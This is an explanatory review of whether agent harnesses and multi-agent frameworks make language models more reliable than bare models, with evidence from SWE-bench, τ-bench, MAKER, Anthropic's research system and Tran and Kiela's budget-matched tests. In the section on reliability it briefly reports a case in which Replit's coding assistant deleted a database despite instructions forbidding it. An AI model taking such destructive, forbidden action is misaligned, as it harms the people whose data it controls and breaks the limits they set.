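# Does an agent framework make a language model more reliable than the bare model?

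## What is being compared: bare models, harnesses and reliability

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. A developer can send it a question directly and read the answer, or run it inside other software that searches files, executes commands, stores notes, checks results or passes messages between several copies of the model. People usually call the second arrangement an agent, and coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. An agent costs more because it typically calls the model many times, while a direct question calls it once. Researchers disagree about whether the extra cost is worthwhile. Some think the surrounding software makes a model dependable enough to use. Others think it mainly adds cost, and that a plain model with the same budget would do about as well. Still others think it depends on the task.

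Some authors apply the word "agent" to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next (*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, 2026). "Harness" is less ambiguous. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, use it for everything around the model: the standing instructions, the tools, the way tool output gets back to the model, and the trimming of conversations that grow too long. Some papers call this a scaffold. An agent framework is a reusable library for building harnesses, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. A bare model, in the strict sense, has no harness.

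### One call and one run

In a bare call, the server converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens, the server turns them back into text, and the exchange ends. If a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a software project's README file, the bare model has no access to the project. It can write a diagram of what such projects usually look like, but the user has to paste it in and check whether it is right.

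*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows the same request through OpenAI's Codex harness. The harness first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's message. The model returns a request to run a command that prints the README file. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Later rounds might list the source files or write the edit. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request.

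The model only proposes actions, and the harness carries them out. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is built on this division and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness controls what input the model receives, which actions are possible, what persists between steps, and whether anything checks the result. In the agent loop described in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the system collects an observation, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, and validates the action before executing it. Many working harnesses omit validation or check only that the request has the right format.

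The stopping rule also varies, as *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) shows in its comparison of several coding harnesses. In OpenCode and goose, two full products, the run ends when the model's output signals that it is done, with no check that the work is complete. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent adds a limit on the number of steps. Mingbird, a harness tuned for small models, also runs executable checks before treating the work as complete. A model that stops too early will therefore fail in one harness but be able to continue working in another.

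Orchestration is the part of a harness that determines which model call comes next and what input that call receives. Some harnesses set the order of steps themselves instead of leaving it to the model. *Pairing Matters* (2026) contrasts loops like the one in Codex with Agentless, a repair system with a predefined pipeline. Agentless first locates the faulty code and then generates a patch. The model produces the output of each stage, and the harness controls when to move on and when to finish.

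Each call in the loop resends everything so far, so the total text sent over a run grows with the square of the run's length, as Bolin acknowledges. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps ends with a transcript of 50,000 tokens, but the model has received about 1.3 million tokens of input. Providers reduce the computation by caching, which reuses earlier work for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, also limits the length of the history. Codex avoids reaching this limit by replacing the history with a shorter version once the conversation passes a threshold. Liu and Han report that mini-SWE-agent doesn't trim the history, so an attempt stops when the history no longer fits.

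### Three meanings of "bare"

Researchers who ask whether a harness helps need something to compare it with, and they do not all choose the same thing.

Strictly, a bare model is one call without tools. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests models on writing a single method from a description, both directly and inside the SWE-agent harness. One model fine-tuned for SWE-agent needed a limit of 75 steps to match a direct call, and the paper concludes that some tasks go better without the harness. The test is narrow because writing a well-specified method is among the most self-contained programming tasks. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for essay grading, where the single agent makes one call per essay and the multi-agent system makes four and performs marginally better overall.

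The strict comparison is hardly worth running for much of what people want agents to do. A model that cannot open files or run tests will struggle to repair a large codebase, but its failure would be little evidence of whether an elaborate harness is better than a simple one. So "bare" has also come to mean a model in a minimal harness. SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether systems can resolve real GitHub issues, keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for this purpose, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with a command line and little else. The original leaderboard had come to mix simple loops with systems that retrieve documents or generate several attempts and review them, which made it hard to tell whether a high score came from the model or the harness.

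This second meaning is loose. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a study of agents for engineering simulation, uses a "Direct Baseline" that consists of strong models inside off-the-shelf coding harnesses, with file editing, a command line and repeated rounds of trial and correction. Despite its name, this baseline is not a bare model. A specialised system that fails to beat it has failed to beat another agent, which doesn't show how the system compares with a model on its own.

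The third meaning concerns budget. Several agents working on one problem use more computation than a single call, and more computation often helps by itself. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) calculates that K agents talking for T rounds make roughly K times T calls, so five agents and three rounds come to fifteen calls against one. A fair comparison would give a single model comparable resources, either by sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one (self-consistency) or by letting the model think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the second method. Its single agent is one direct call with the entire budget of thinking tokens (those used for intermediate reasoning), while the multi-agent systems divide the same budget among their members.

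The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine published studies and found 123 paired comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy pass (one model call that takes the most likely token at each step). When the baseline instead sampled several answers, 53 of those 123 advantages disappeared or turned negative, although the multi-agent systems were unchanged. This proportion is not an estimate for the whole field, because six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits.

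Most recent head-to-head studies use the second or third meaning. Work on coding agents usually uses the second, and work that tries to separate the effects of collaboration from those of computation usually uses the third. Papers that evaluate multi-agent systems still often use the strict meaning, with one greedy pass as their only comparison, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out. That comparison does not control for the agents' extra computation.

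Which of the three baselines is correct depends on the purpose of the comparison, so the claim that an agent beat the model is ambiguous unless the baseline is stated. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a score supports different conclusions depending on what is being tested. The harness should stay fixed across models if the model is being tested, but each entrant may use its own if the whole system is. By the same reasoning, a company deciding whether to build an agent at all needs the strict comparison, while one that already has a simple agent and is considering adding four more needs the budget-matched one.

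### Five types of architecture

Frameworks also differ in how they arrange the calls. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) uses a common five-type scheme to sort 22 widely used open-source frameworks.

In a single-agent architecture, one agent does all the planning, acting and observing. No information is lost in handovers between agents, but one context has to hold the whole task. AutoGPT, LangChain and Microsoft's TaskWeaver are single-agent frameworks.

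A role-based architecture has several agents with different jobs, such as writing a solution or reviewing it. The agents exchange messages under rules that the developer sets, and often the same model is used for every role, with different instructions for each. This is the largest category, with 13 of the 22 frameworks, including AutoGen, CrewAI and Camel.

In a hierarchical architecture, a planning agent at the top breaks the task into pieces, and agents below it carry them out. MetaGPT and Google's Agent Development Kit are examples.

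In a modular architecture, the developer assembles the system from separate components, such as a planner, a memory store and a set of tool connections, and should be able to replace one without changing the others. Mastra and Upsonic follow this design.

A graph-based architecture represents the workflow as a directed graph. Each node is an agent or a task, and the edges determine which node can run next and what information it receives. A developer can, for example, route a failed test back to the step that wrote the code. LangGraph is the only one of the 22 frameworks in this category.

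These labels describe different properties. "Role-based" and "hierarchical" describe which agents communicate with each other, whereas "modular" and "graph-based" describe how a developer organises the program. A LangGraph program, for example, can contain one agent or a hierarchy of ten. Rasheed and colleagues sorted each framework by its primary focus, which is reasonable for a catalogue, but it means that a score for a "graph-based architecture" measures only one library in one configuration. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) instead groups systems by what they can do, with separate families for agents that use tools, agents with long-term memory and agents that plan and revise their own work.

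### What counts as reliable

Benchmark scores usually measure the average share of tasks solved, but reliability is broader. Nowaczyk defines it as "the consistent achievement of intended outcomes under stated conditions", within acceptable limits on safety and resources, and with evidence that the ways of failing are known and recoverable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw similar criteria from practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and turn them into twelve formal metrics.

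Four properties matter most when comparing bare models and harnesses. A reliable system gives the same outcome when someone repeats the task. It is stable under small changes of input, so a customer who writes "end my plan" gets the same treatment as one who writes "cancel my subscription". Its cost stays within bounds, though in a loop, retries and a growing context can multiply the bill without affecting the accuracy figure. And users can foresee its failures, either because it fails on recognisable kinds of task or because its stated confidence matches its real success rate. Rabanser and colleagues add the severity of failures, which they score separately because, they argue, an average would hide rare disasters. An agent's errors can do more damage than a bare model's wrong text, and they cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a database despite instructions that forbade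 it.

Repetition is the easiest of these to measure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a metric called pass^k, which is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It is stricter than an older metric, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. An airline would be better served by pass^k, because each of its customers gets only one attempt.

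To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times and count the successes. They then divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 28 divided by 45, or about 0.62, while pass@2 is about 0.98.

Success rates can fall steeply when a model has to succeed on every one of several attempts. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

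In an invented example, two systems both succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 0.9 chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 0.43. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 0.8 chance on the rest, so its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8 to the eighth power (0.17), or 0.58. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. A third system that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would have a pass^8 of 0.90, and a user who knew which tasks it failed could rely on it completely for the others.

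Pass^k is therefore not a substitute for accuracy. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both, treating success on a single attempt as capability and success on every repeated run as reliability. Few studies do this, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for giving only the single-attempt score, often from one run. A simpler check is to rerun the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with nothing changed. Liu and Han call the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs the flip rate. If swapping one harness for another flips no more tasks than a rerun does, the swap may have had no effect.

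Errors can also compound within a single attempt. If any uncorrected mistake is fatal, a long agent run succeeds only when every step does. A 100-step run in which each step succeeds 99% of the time would then succeed only about 37% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Xu treats this compounding of small errors as a central difficulty of long tasks, as do Guo and colleagues. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures it by tracking how pass^k declines as tasks take longer.

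The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, and neither is exactly true. A model can notice a failed command and try again, while a misreading at step three can cause errors in every later step. But the arithmetic shows how a harness could help or hurt. Suppose a checker catches and repairs half of all errors, so that each step succeeds 99.5% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 37% to 61%. If the extra checking and message-passing also double the number of steps, each with a 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance of success falls back to 37% and the run costs at least twice as much.

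## The case that orchestration adds reliability

Small errors compound over a long task, and nothing in a bare model call catches them. People who favour orchestration expect models to keep making errors, so they want the surrounding software to catch them before they spread. Guo and colleagues argue that a better model often brings a direct and predictable gain in question answering, while performance on long tasks also depends heavily on the harness.

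A harness can make a model more reliable by returning feedback from a real environment, checking answers, splitting a task into small steps and voting on each one, or giving parallel work separate contexts. The evidence is much better for some of these methods than for others.

### Feedback from a real environment

A harness can reveal a mistake by running the model's command and returning the result, which a bare model would have to guess. Guo and colleagues distinguish this kind of feedback from feedforward. Better prompts, retrieved documents and stored notes are feedforward, which improves what goes into a step but cannot reveal that the step went wrong. If a function no longer exists in the installed version of a library, for example, the error message will show it, even when the model's training data suggested that it did.

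The early results on SWE-bench are the usual historical example. In the original 2023 tests, a retrieval program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its patch in one go, without running anything. The best model, Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the issues. In 2024, the SWE-agent harness let GPT-4 Turbo search, view and edit files and run programs, and it resolved about 12.5%. Because the two models differ, the harness may not account for all of the sixfold rise. But SWE-agent's developers also kept the same model and changed only the commands it could use, and Guo and colleagues report that this improved performance substantially. Anthropic has since reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on a subset of SWE-bench problems that engineers had verified as solvable. Comparisons on SWE-bench now usually use a minimal harness as the baseline, so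 there is little recent evidence about how bare models perform on it.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, comes closer to a true comparison of a bare model with a wrapped one, because a model can attempt the questions without tools. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview, described in its *System Card* (2026), both ways. The model scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, page fetching, code execution and automatic shortening of its context, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the results. The share of wrong answers fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, a reduction of a little under a fifth.

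A model with web search could find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript. An answer counted as wrong if Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed that the run had retrieved it from such a source.

The gain of 7.9 points is real but modest, and some of it could come from extra computation rather than the tools, since the version with tools could use up to 3 million tokens per question. Exam questions also require no action in the world, and answering them depends more on looking things up and calculating than on recovering from a failed step, where the argument for feedback is strongest. Both figures are averages, so they measure accuracy, not whether the model would get the same questions right on a second attempt.

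The choice of model can matter as much as the tools. The AI development company Vellum lists later results on the same exam in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with tools. That gap is almost the same size as Mythos Preview's gain from having tools, although OpenAI and Anthropic may not have provided identical tools.

Feedback is also of little use if the harness discards what the model learned from it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, for $26,000, in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, for $19,000, in a harness that preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

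This study compares harnesses with each other and includes no bare model, like the comparisons of coding harnesses that sometimes find large differences. It shows that changing the harness can greatly change both score and cost, even when the model stays the same. But a sceptic could fairly read it as evidence against orchestration, because the standard harness discarded reasoning the model had already done and the better one mostly stopped doing so.

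### Independent checking

Many tasks have no test suite, but a harness can still check the model's answer before it reaches the user, using a program, a set of rules or another model call. How much the check helps depends on how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its attempts right, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The checker passes 665 of the right answers and rejects the other 35. It also passes 30 wrong answers, so 665 of the 695 accepted answers are right, or 96%. If the checker instead passed 80% of wrong answers, it would accept 240 of them along with the same 665 right ones. Only 73% of accepted answers would then be right, barely more than the 70% without a checker.

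Passing a checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the checker's pass rate for right answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. The odds here start at 7 to 3. The first checker multiplies them by 9.5, to about 22 to 1, and the second multiplies them by about 1.2. A checker that rejected half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would not improve accuracy.

A checker is likely to pass wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes as the model. If a model misreads an ambiguous clause in a contract, a second call to the same model with the same text will probably misread it too and approve the answer. A compiler can neither make that mistake nor catch it, because it does not read the contract. So a checker helps only as far as its errors are independent of the model's. Its accuracy on other answers is a poor guide to how well it will catch the particular mistakes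 this model makes.

The 96% also applies only to accepted answers. The harness usually retries the 305 it rejected. If each new attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, 96% of the final answers are right, after an average of 1.44 attempts each plus the checks.

But models often succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, as the τ-bench results suggested. In the extreme case, the model is always right on 70% of tasks and always wrong on the rest. Each retry on a hard task then produces another wrong answer that the checker might accept. With up to five attempts, the checker accepts a wrong answer on 41% of the hard tasks, and the accuracy of accepted answers falls to 85%. With unlimited retries, it falls to 70%. A harness that stops and reports a failure would be more reliable than one that keeps retrying.

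*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of checking in practice. Its pipeline turns a written description of a building frame into a script for OpenSeesPy, a Python library for structural analysis. One agent extracts the dimensions and loads, and another plans the construction bay by bay and storey by storey. Two more work in parallel, one calculating the joint coordinates and the other defining the beams and columns. Further agents assign the loads and write the code.

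The harness checks the work at two points. After planning, it compares the number of bays and construction steps in the plan with the numbers extracted from the description. After the geometry stage, ordinary Python functions check for duplicate joints, duplicate beams or columns, members whose ends match no joint, and joints that no member uses. If a check fails, the agents responsible run again, up to five times.

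Geng and colleagues ran 20 frame problems ten times each. The system was right on every run for 18 of them and on nine runs out of ten for the other two. Its average accuracy was 99%, and its pass^10 was 90%. Each problem cost about two cents or less. They also tested the same design with one model in every role, an older pipeline of their own, and two well-known models that wrote the script directly from the description.

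| System | Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New pipeline | GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B | 99% |
| New pipeline | GPT-OSS 120B only | 90% |
| New pipeline | Llama 3.3 70B only | 79% |
| New pipeline | Qwen3 235B only | 69% |
| Older sequential pipeline | Llama 3.3 70B | 91% |
| Direct prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% |
| Direct prompt | GPT-4o | 0% |

The difference between 37% and 99% does not isolate what the pipeline adds, because the bare models are different from the ones inside the system. The agents also received rules written by engineers, including formulas for the coordinates of each joint, while the bare models had only the description of the problem. A bare GPT-OSS or Llama with the same rules in its prompt would have been a better comparison.

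It is also unclear how much the checks contributed, because Geng and colleagues did not run the system without them. With Llama alone, the new pipeline scored 79% and the older one 91%, so the new design is not better for every model. Much of its success seems to come from giving the reasoning roles to GPT-OSS and the translation roles to Llama.

One of the Llama failures suggests why catching an error may not be enough. The planning agent repeated steps it had already planned, which left more construction steps than storeys. The first checkpoint compares those two numbers, but the run still failed, probably because the same model kept making the same kind of mistake until its retries ran out.

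### Small steps with a vote on each

A harness can also correct errors without a separate checker, by asking the model the same question several times and choosing an answer by vote. Self-consistency takes a single vote, on the final answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to every step. Its system, MAKER, is the clearest demonstration that a harness can make an unreliable model reliable, at least on one kind of task.

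The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. In the earlier experiments that Meyerson and colleagues build on, leading reasoning models wrote out the whole solution in one go. They did well up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero.

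MAKER uses a fresh model call for each move, so the model never has to read the full record of earlier moves. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Meyerson and colleagues argue that models become less reliable as their context fills up, and they found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

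The voting rule is called first-to-ahead-by-k. The harness keeps drawing answers for a move until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues observed in answers of normal length. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the error rate drops to about one in a million per move, and the chance of a perfect run is about 35%. With a lead of three, the error rate is about one in a billion and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%.

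The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost of a run rises only slightly faster than its length. This depends on keeping the steps small. If one call had to produce many moves, a single error would make the whole batch wrong, and matching batches would become rare. By the paper's formula, at one error per 1,000 moves, a run in batches of 10,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as a run in single moves.

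Meyerson and colleagues ran the twenty-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without extended reasoning, and a required lead of three votes. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They had compared several models beforehand and found that more expensive reasoning models would have added thousands of dollars to the cost. The result supports the idea that a harness can substitute for a stronger model, but it doesn't establish that cheaper models generally gain more from one.

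The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but they were not entirely independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and it kept generating text. Badly formatted answers tended to have a similar cause. MAKER discards both kinds and samples again, whereas many harnesses would try to repair the formatting.

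To test whether discarding long or badly formatted answers helped, Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves. There were many more when the harness kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers reduced the number, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

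Voting has the same weakness as a checker. All the voters are copies of one model, so a question that misleads one may mislead the rest. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23%, so the system is wrong more consistently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, and they describe correlated errors as an open problem.

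MAKER also needs someone to know the steps in advance. The Towers of Hanoi has a known strategy, which the researchers put in every prompt. Each move has one right answer, so the harness can count votes by exact match. Because the researchers already knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and choose the required vote lead before paying for the full run.

Few of the tasks people give to agents are like this. A person fixing a bug does not know at the start how many steps it will take or which file comes next, so there is no list of steps to vote on, and two good patches will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (finding one), and they claim success only at execution. Their early experiments, in which agents themselves divided up the problem of multiplying large numbers, were promising.

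The paper acknowledges that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle, and writing one is usually the better choice when a task is this well specified. Step-by-step voting is more useful when the procedure is fixed but each step requires interpreting language, such as extracting the same twelve fields from a million differently worded invoices. The Hanoi result makes it plausible that voting would work on such tasks, but the experiment did not test this.

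### Separate contexts for parallel work

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how, in a long coding session, every file a single agent opens and every idea it abandons stays in its context window, slowing responses and raising the cost. A subagent is a second model instance with its own context, so it can read fifty pages and send the main agent only a one-paragraph summary. Several subagents can also work at the same time, and a bad early guess by one does not influence the others.

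Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, is the best-known report of a benefit. In the company's Research feature, a lead agent plans the search and saves the plan to memory, because the harness cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings, and decides whether to create more. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the research report to their sources.

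Anthropic compared a multi-agent system, in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Opus 4 working alone. The multi-agent system did 90.2% better on the company's internal research evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

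The 90.2% is a relative gain, and the article does not give the scores behind it. If the evaluation used a scale from 0 to 100, the single agent scored at most about 53, since a 90.2% gain on anything higher would exceed 100. The score might have risen from 20 to 38 or from 50 to 95, a big difference to someone deciding whether to rely on the system. Anthropic also evaluated its own product on its own private test. The result may still be right, but outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation or see how well the tasks suited the design.

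The extra performance required many more tokens. Anthropic found that its agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit of using several agents to their ability to use more tokens on a problem.

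This explanation lends considerable support to the critics, because if most of the improvement comes from using more tokens, a single agent with the same token budget might do nearly as well. Anthropic responds that one agent often cannot use such a budget because its context fills up first.

Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 4.5 on another internal set of difficult search problems and reported the scores in the model's system card. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% working alone. When it led subagents, it had no search tool and had to delegate. It scored 87.0% with subagents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and 92.3% with copies of itself. Using copies reduced the share of problems it got wrong from about 25% to under 8%. Anthropic ran each problem between three and eight times, so the averages are steadier than those of most agent studies.

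The score in that test depended heavily on the lead agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both leader and subagents, the score was 66.5%, lower than Opus 4.5 achieved alone. With Opus 4.5 leading the same Sonnet subagents, it was 85.4%. On these figures, someone choosing between a better model and more subagents would have done better to upgrade the model first.

A single agent can also get some of the benefit of separate contexts by using them one after another. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. With a harness that only cleared old search results, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. When it could also save notes and start again in an empty context, it scored 72.9%. These were single runs, so the five-point difference is weak evidence, but it suggests that subagents help partly because they start with an empty context.

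Anthropic's June 2025 article persuaded some skeptics. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in the post *Anthropic* (2025) that it had changed his mind about running several prompts in parallel. He had seen little reason to do so when one careful prompt to a strong model would usually be enough.

Anthropic's advice has varied. Its guide for business customers, *Building Effective AI Agents*, recommends starting with a simple agent, but recommends a multi-agent architecture for the highest accuracy. It also warns against relying on a single agent when the answer has to be perfect on the first try every time. The research results do not support that warning. They show that multi-agent systems have a higher average on broad searches, but a system with a higher average could still fail the same customer's request every time.

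The company is more cautious about other kinds of work. Its June 2025 article says that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. According to gu-log (2026), Cara Phillips and colleagues at Anthropic published a guide in January 2026 to when multi-agent systems are worth building. A passage quoted in the Korean blog post *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (2026) describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompting of a single agent gave equivalent results.

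## The case that orchestration mostly adds cost

Most critics of orchestration accept that a model should be able to run commands and read the results. They object to what developers tend to add after that, such as extra agents, fixed workflows and long instructions. Anthropic described teams whose elaborate designs did no better than one well-prompted agent, which is what these critics would expect. They argue that agents lose information when they hand work to each other, that rules written in advance hinder a strong model, and that many reported gains come from studies that left out a cheap alternative.

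### Information lost in handovers

In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He opens it by calling agent frameworks "surprisingly disappointing" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *The Case Against Multi-Agents*).

Yan's best-known example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A lead agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that doesn't match, and the lead agent has to reconcile the two. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* quotes Yan's diagnosis: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." Each subagent had to decide something its instructions left open without seeing what the other had chosen, so their work conflicted even though neither made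 an obvious mistake. A single agent that drew the background first would have had it in context when drawing the bird.

Yan's remedy, according to the guide *Cognition / Devin*, is to give each agent the full record of what the others have done, instead of a message describing its own subtask. That would prevent many conflicts, but every agent would then have to read everything, which removes much of the reason for separate contexts.

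Tran and Kiela give the worry about handovers a mathematical form. They start from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which holds that processing data cannot add information about anything else. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything in a single agent's context (including its reasoning so far), and M a message that one agent writes from C for the next. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because M comes from C alone,

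I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the context contains two clues. The first clue rules out two answers, and the second rules out one of the remaining two. An agent with both clues can name the answer. If its message to the next agent omits the second clue, two answers remain, and any later agent that sees only the message will be right at most half the time, however well it reasons.

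The lowest error rate possible with the full context C also cannot be higher than the lowest possible with the message M. An agent with C could always write M itself, ignore everything else and answer from M.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all without tools. Every system had the same maximum number of thinking tokens per question, and a model graded the answers against the correct ones.

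Tran and Kiela compared the single agent's one call with five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps, a worker answered each in turn, and an aggregator wrote the final answer. The parallel design gave independent subtasks to separate workers. The roles design used two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate design, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble design, a judge chose among several independent answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

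| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

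The single agent had the highest average at every budget except the smallest. The sequential design, which Tran and Kiela consider the closest counterpart to a single agent, scored about four points lower at budgets of 1,000 tokens and above. The gap varied a lot between models. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model scored 40.7% alone and 32.0% in the sequential design. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% and 67.0% on FRAMES.

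Three of the multi-agent designs had almost caught up with the single agent when the limit was 10,000 tokens, but they did so by spending tokens that the single agent left unused. The single agent usually stopped well below the limit. On FRAMES, Qwen3 alone used about 1,300 thinking tokens and got 26.3% right. The ensemble used about 5,600, roughly four times as many, for the same score, so anyone paying by the token would pay more for no gain in accuracy.

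At 100 tokens, most multi-agent systems beat the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this because no system could reason usefully with so few tokens. A more interesting exception is that debate using Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the plain single call on MuSiQue at every token budget (45.8% against 42.8% at 10,000 tokens).

The Gemini budgets were less strictly equal than the others, however, because Google's setting is a guide and not a hard limit. At a nominal 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 250 words of thinking as a single agent and about 500 in the sequential design. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, its MuSiQue score at 2,000 tokens rose from 33.4% to 36.9%. Some of the apparent benefit of using several agents with Gemini may therefore come from longer thinking.

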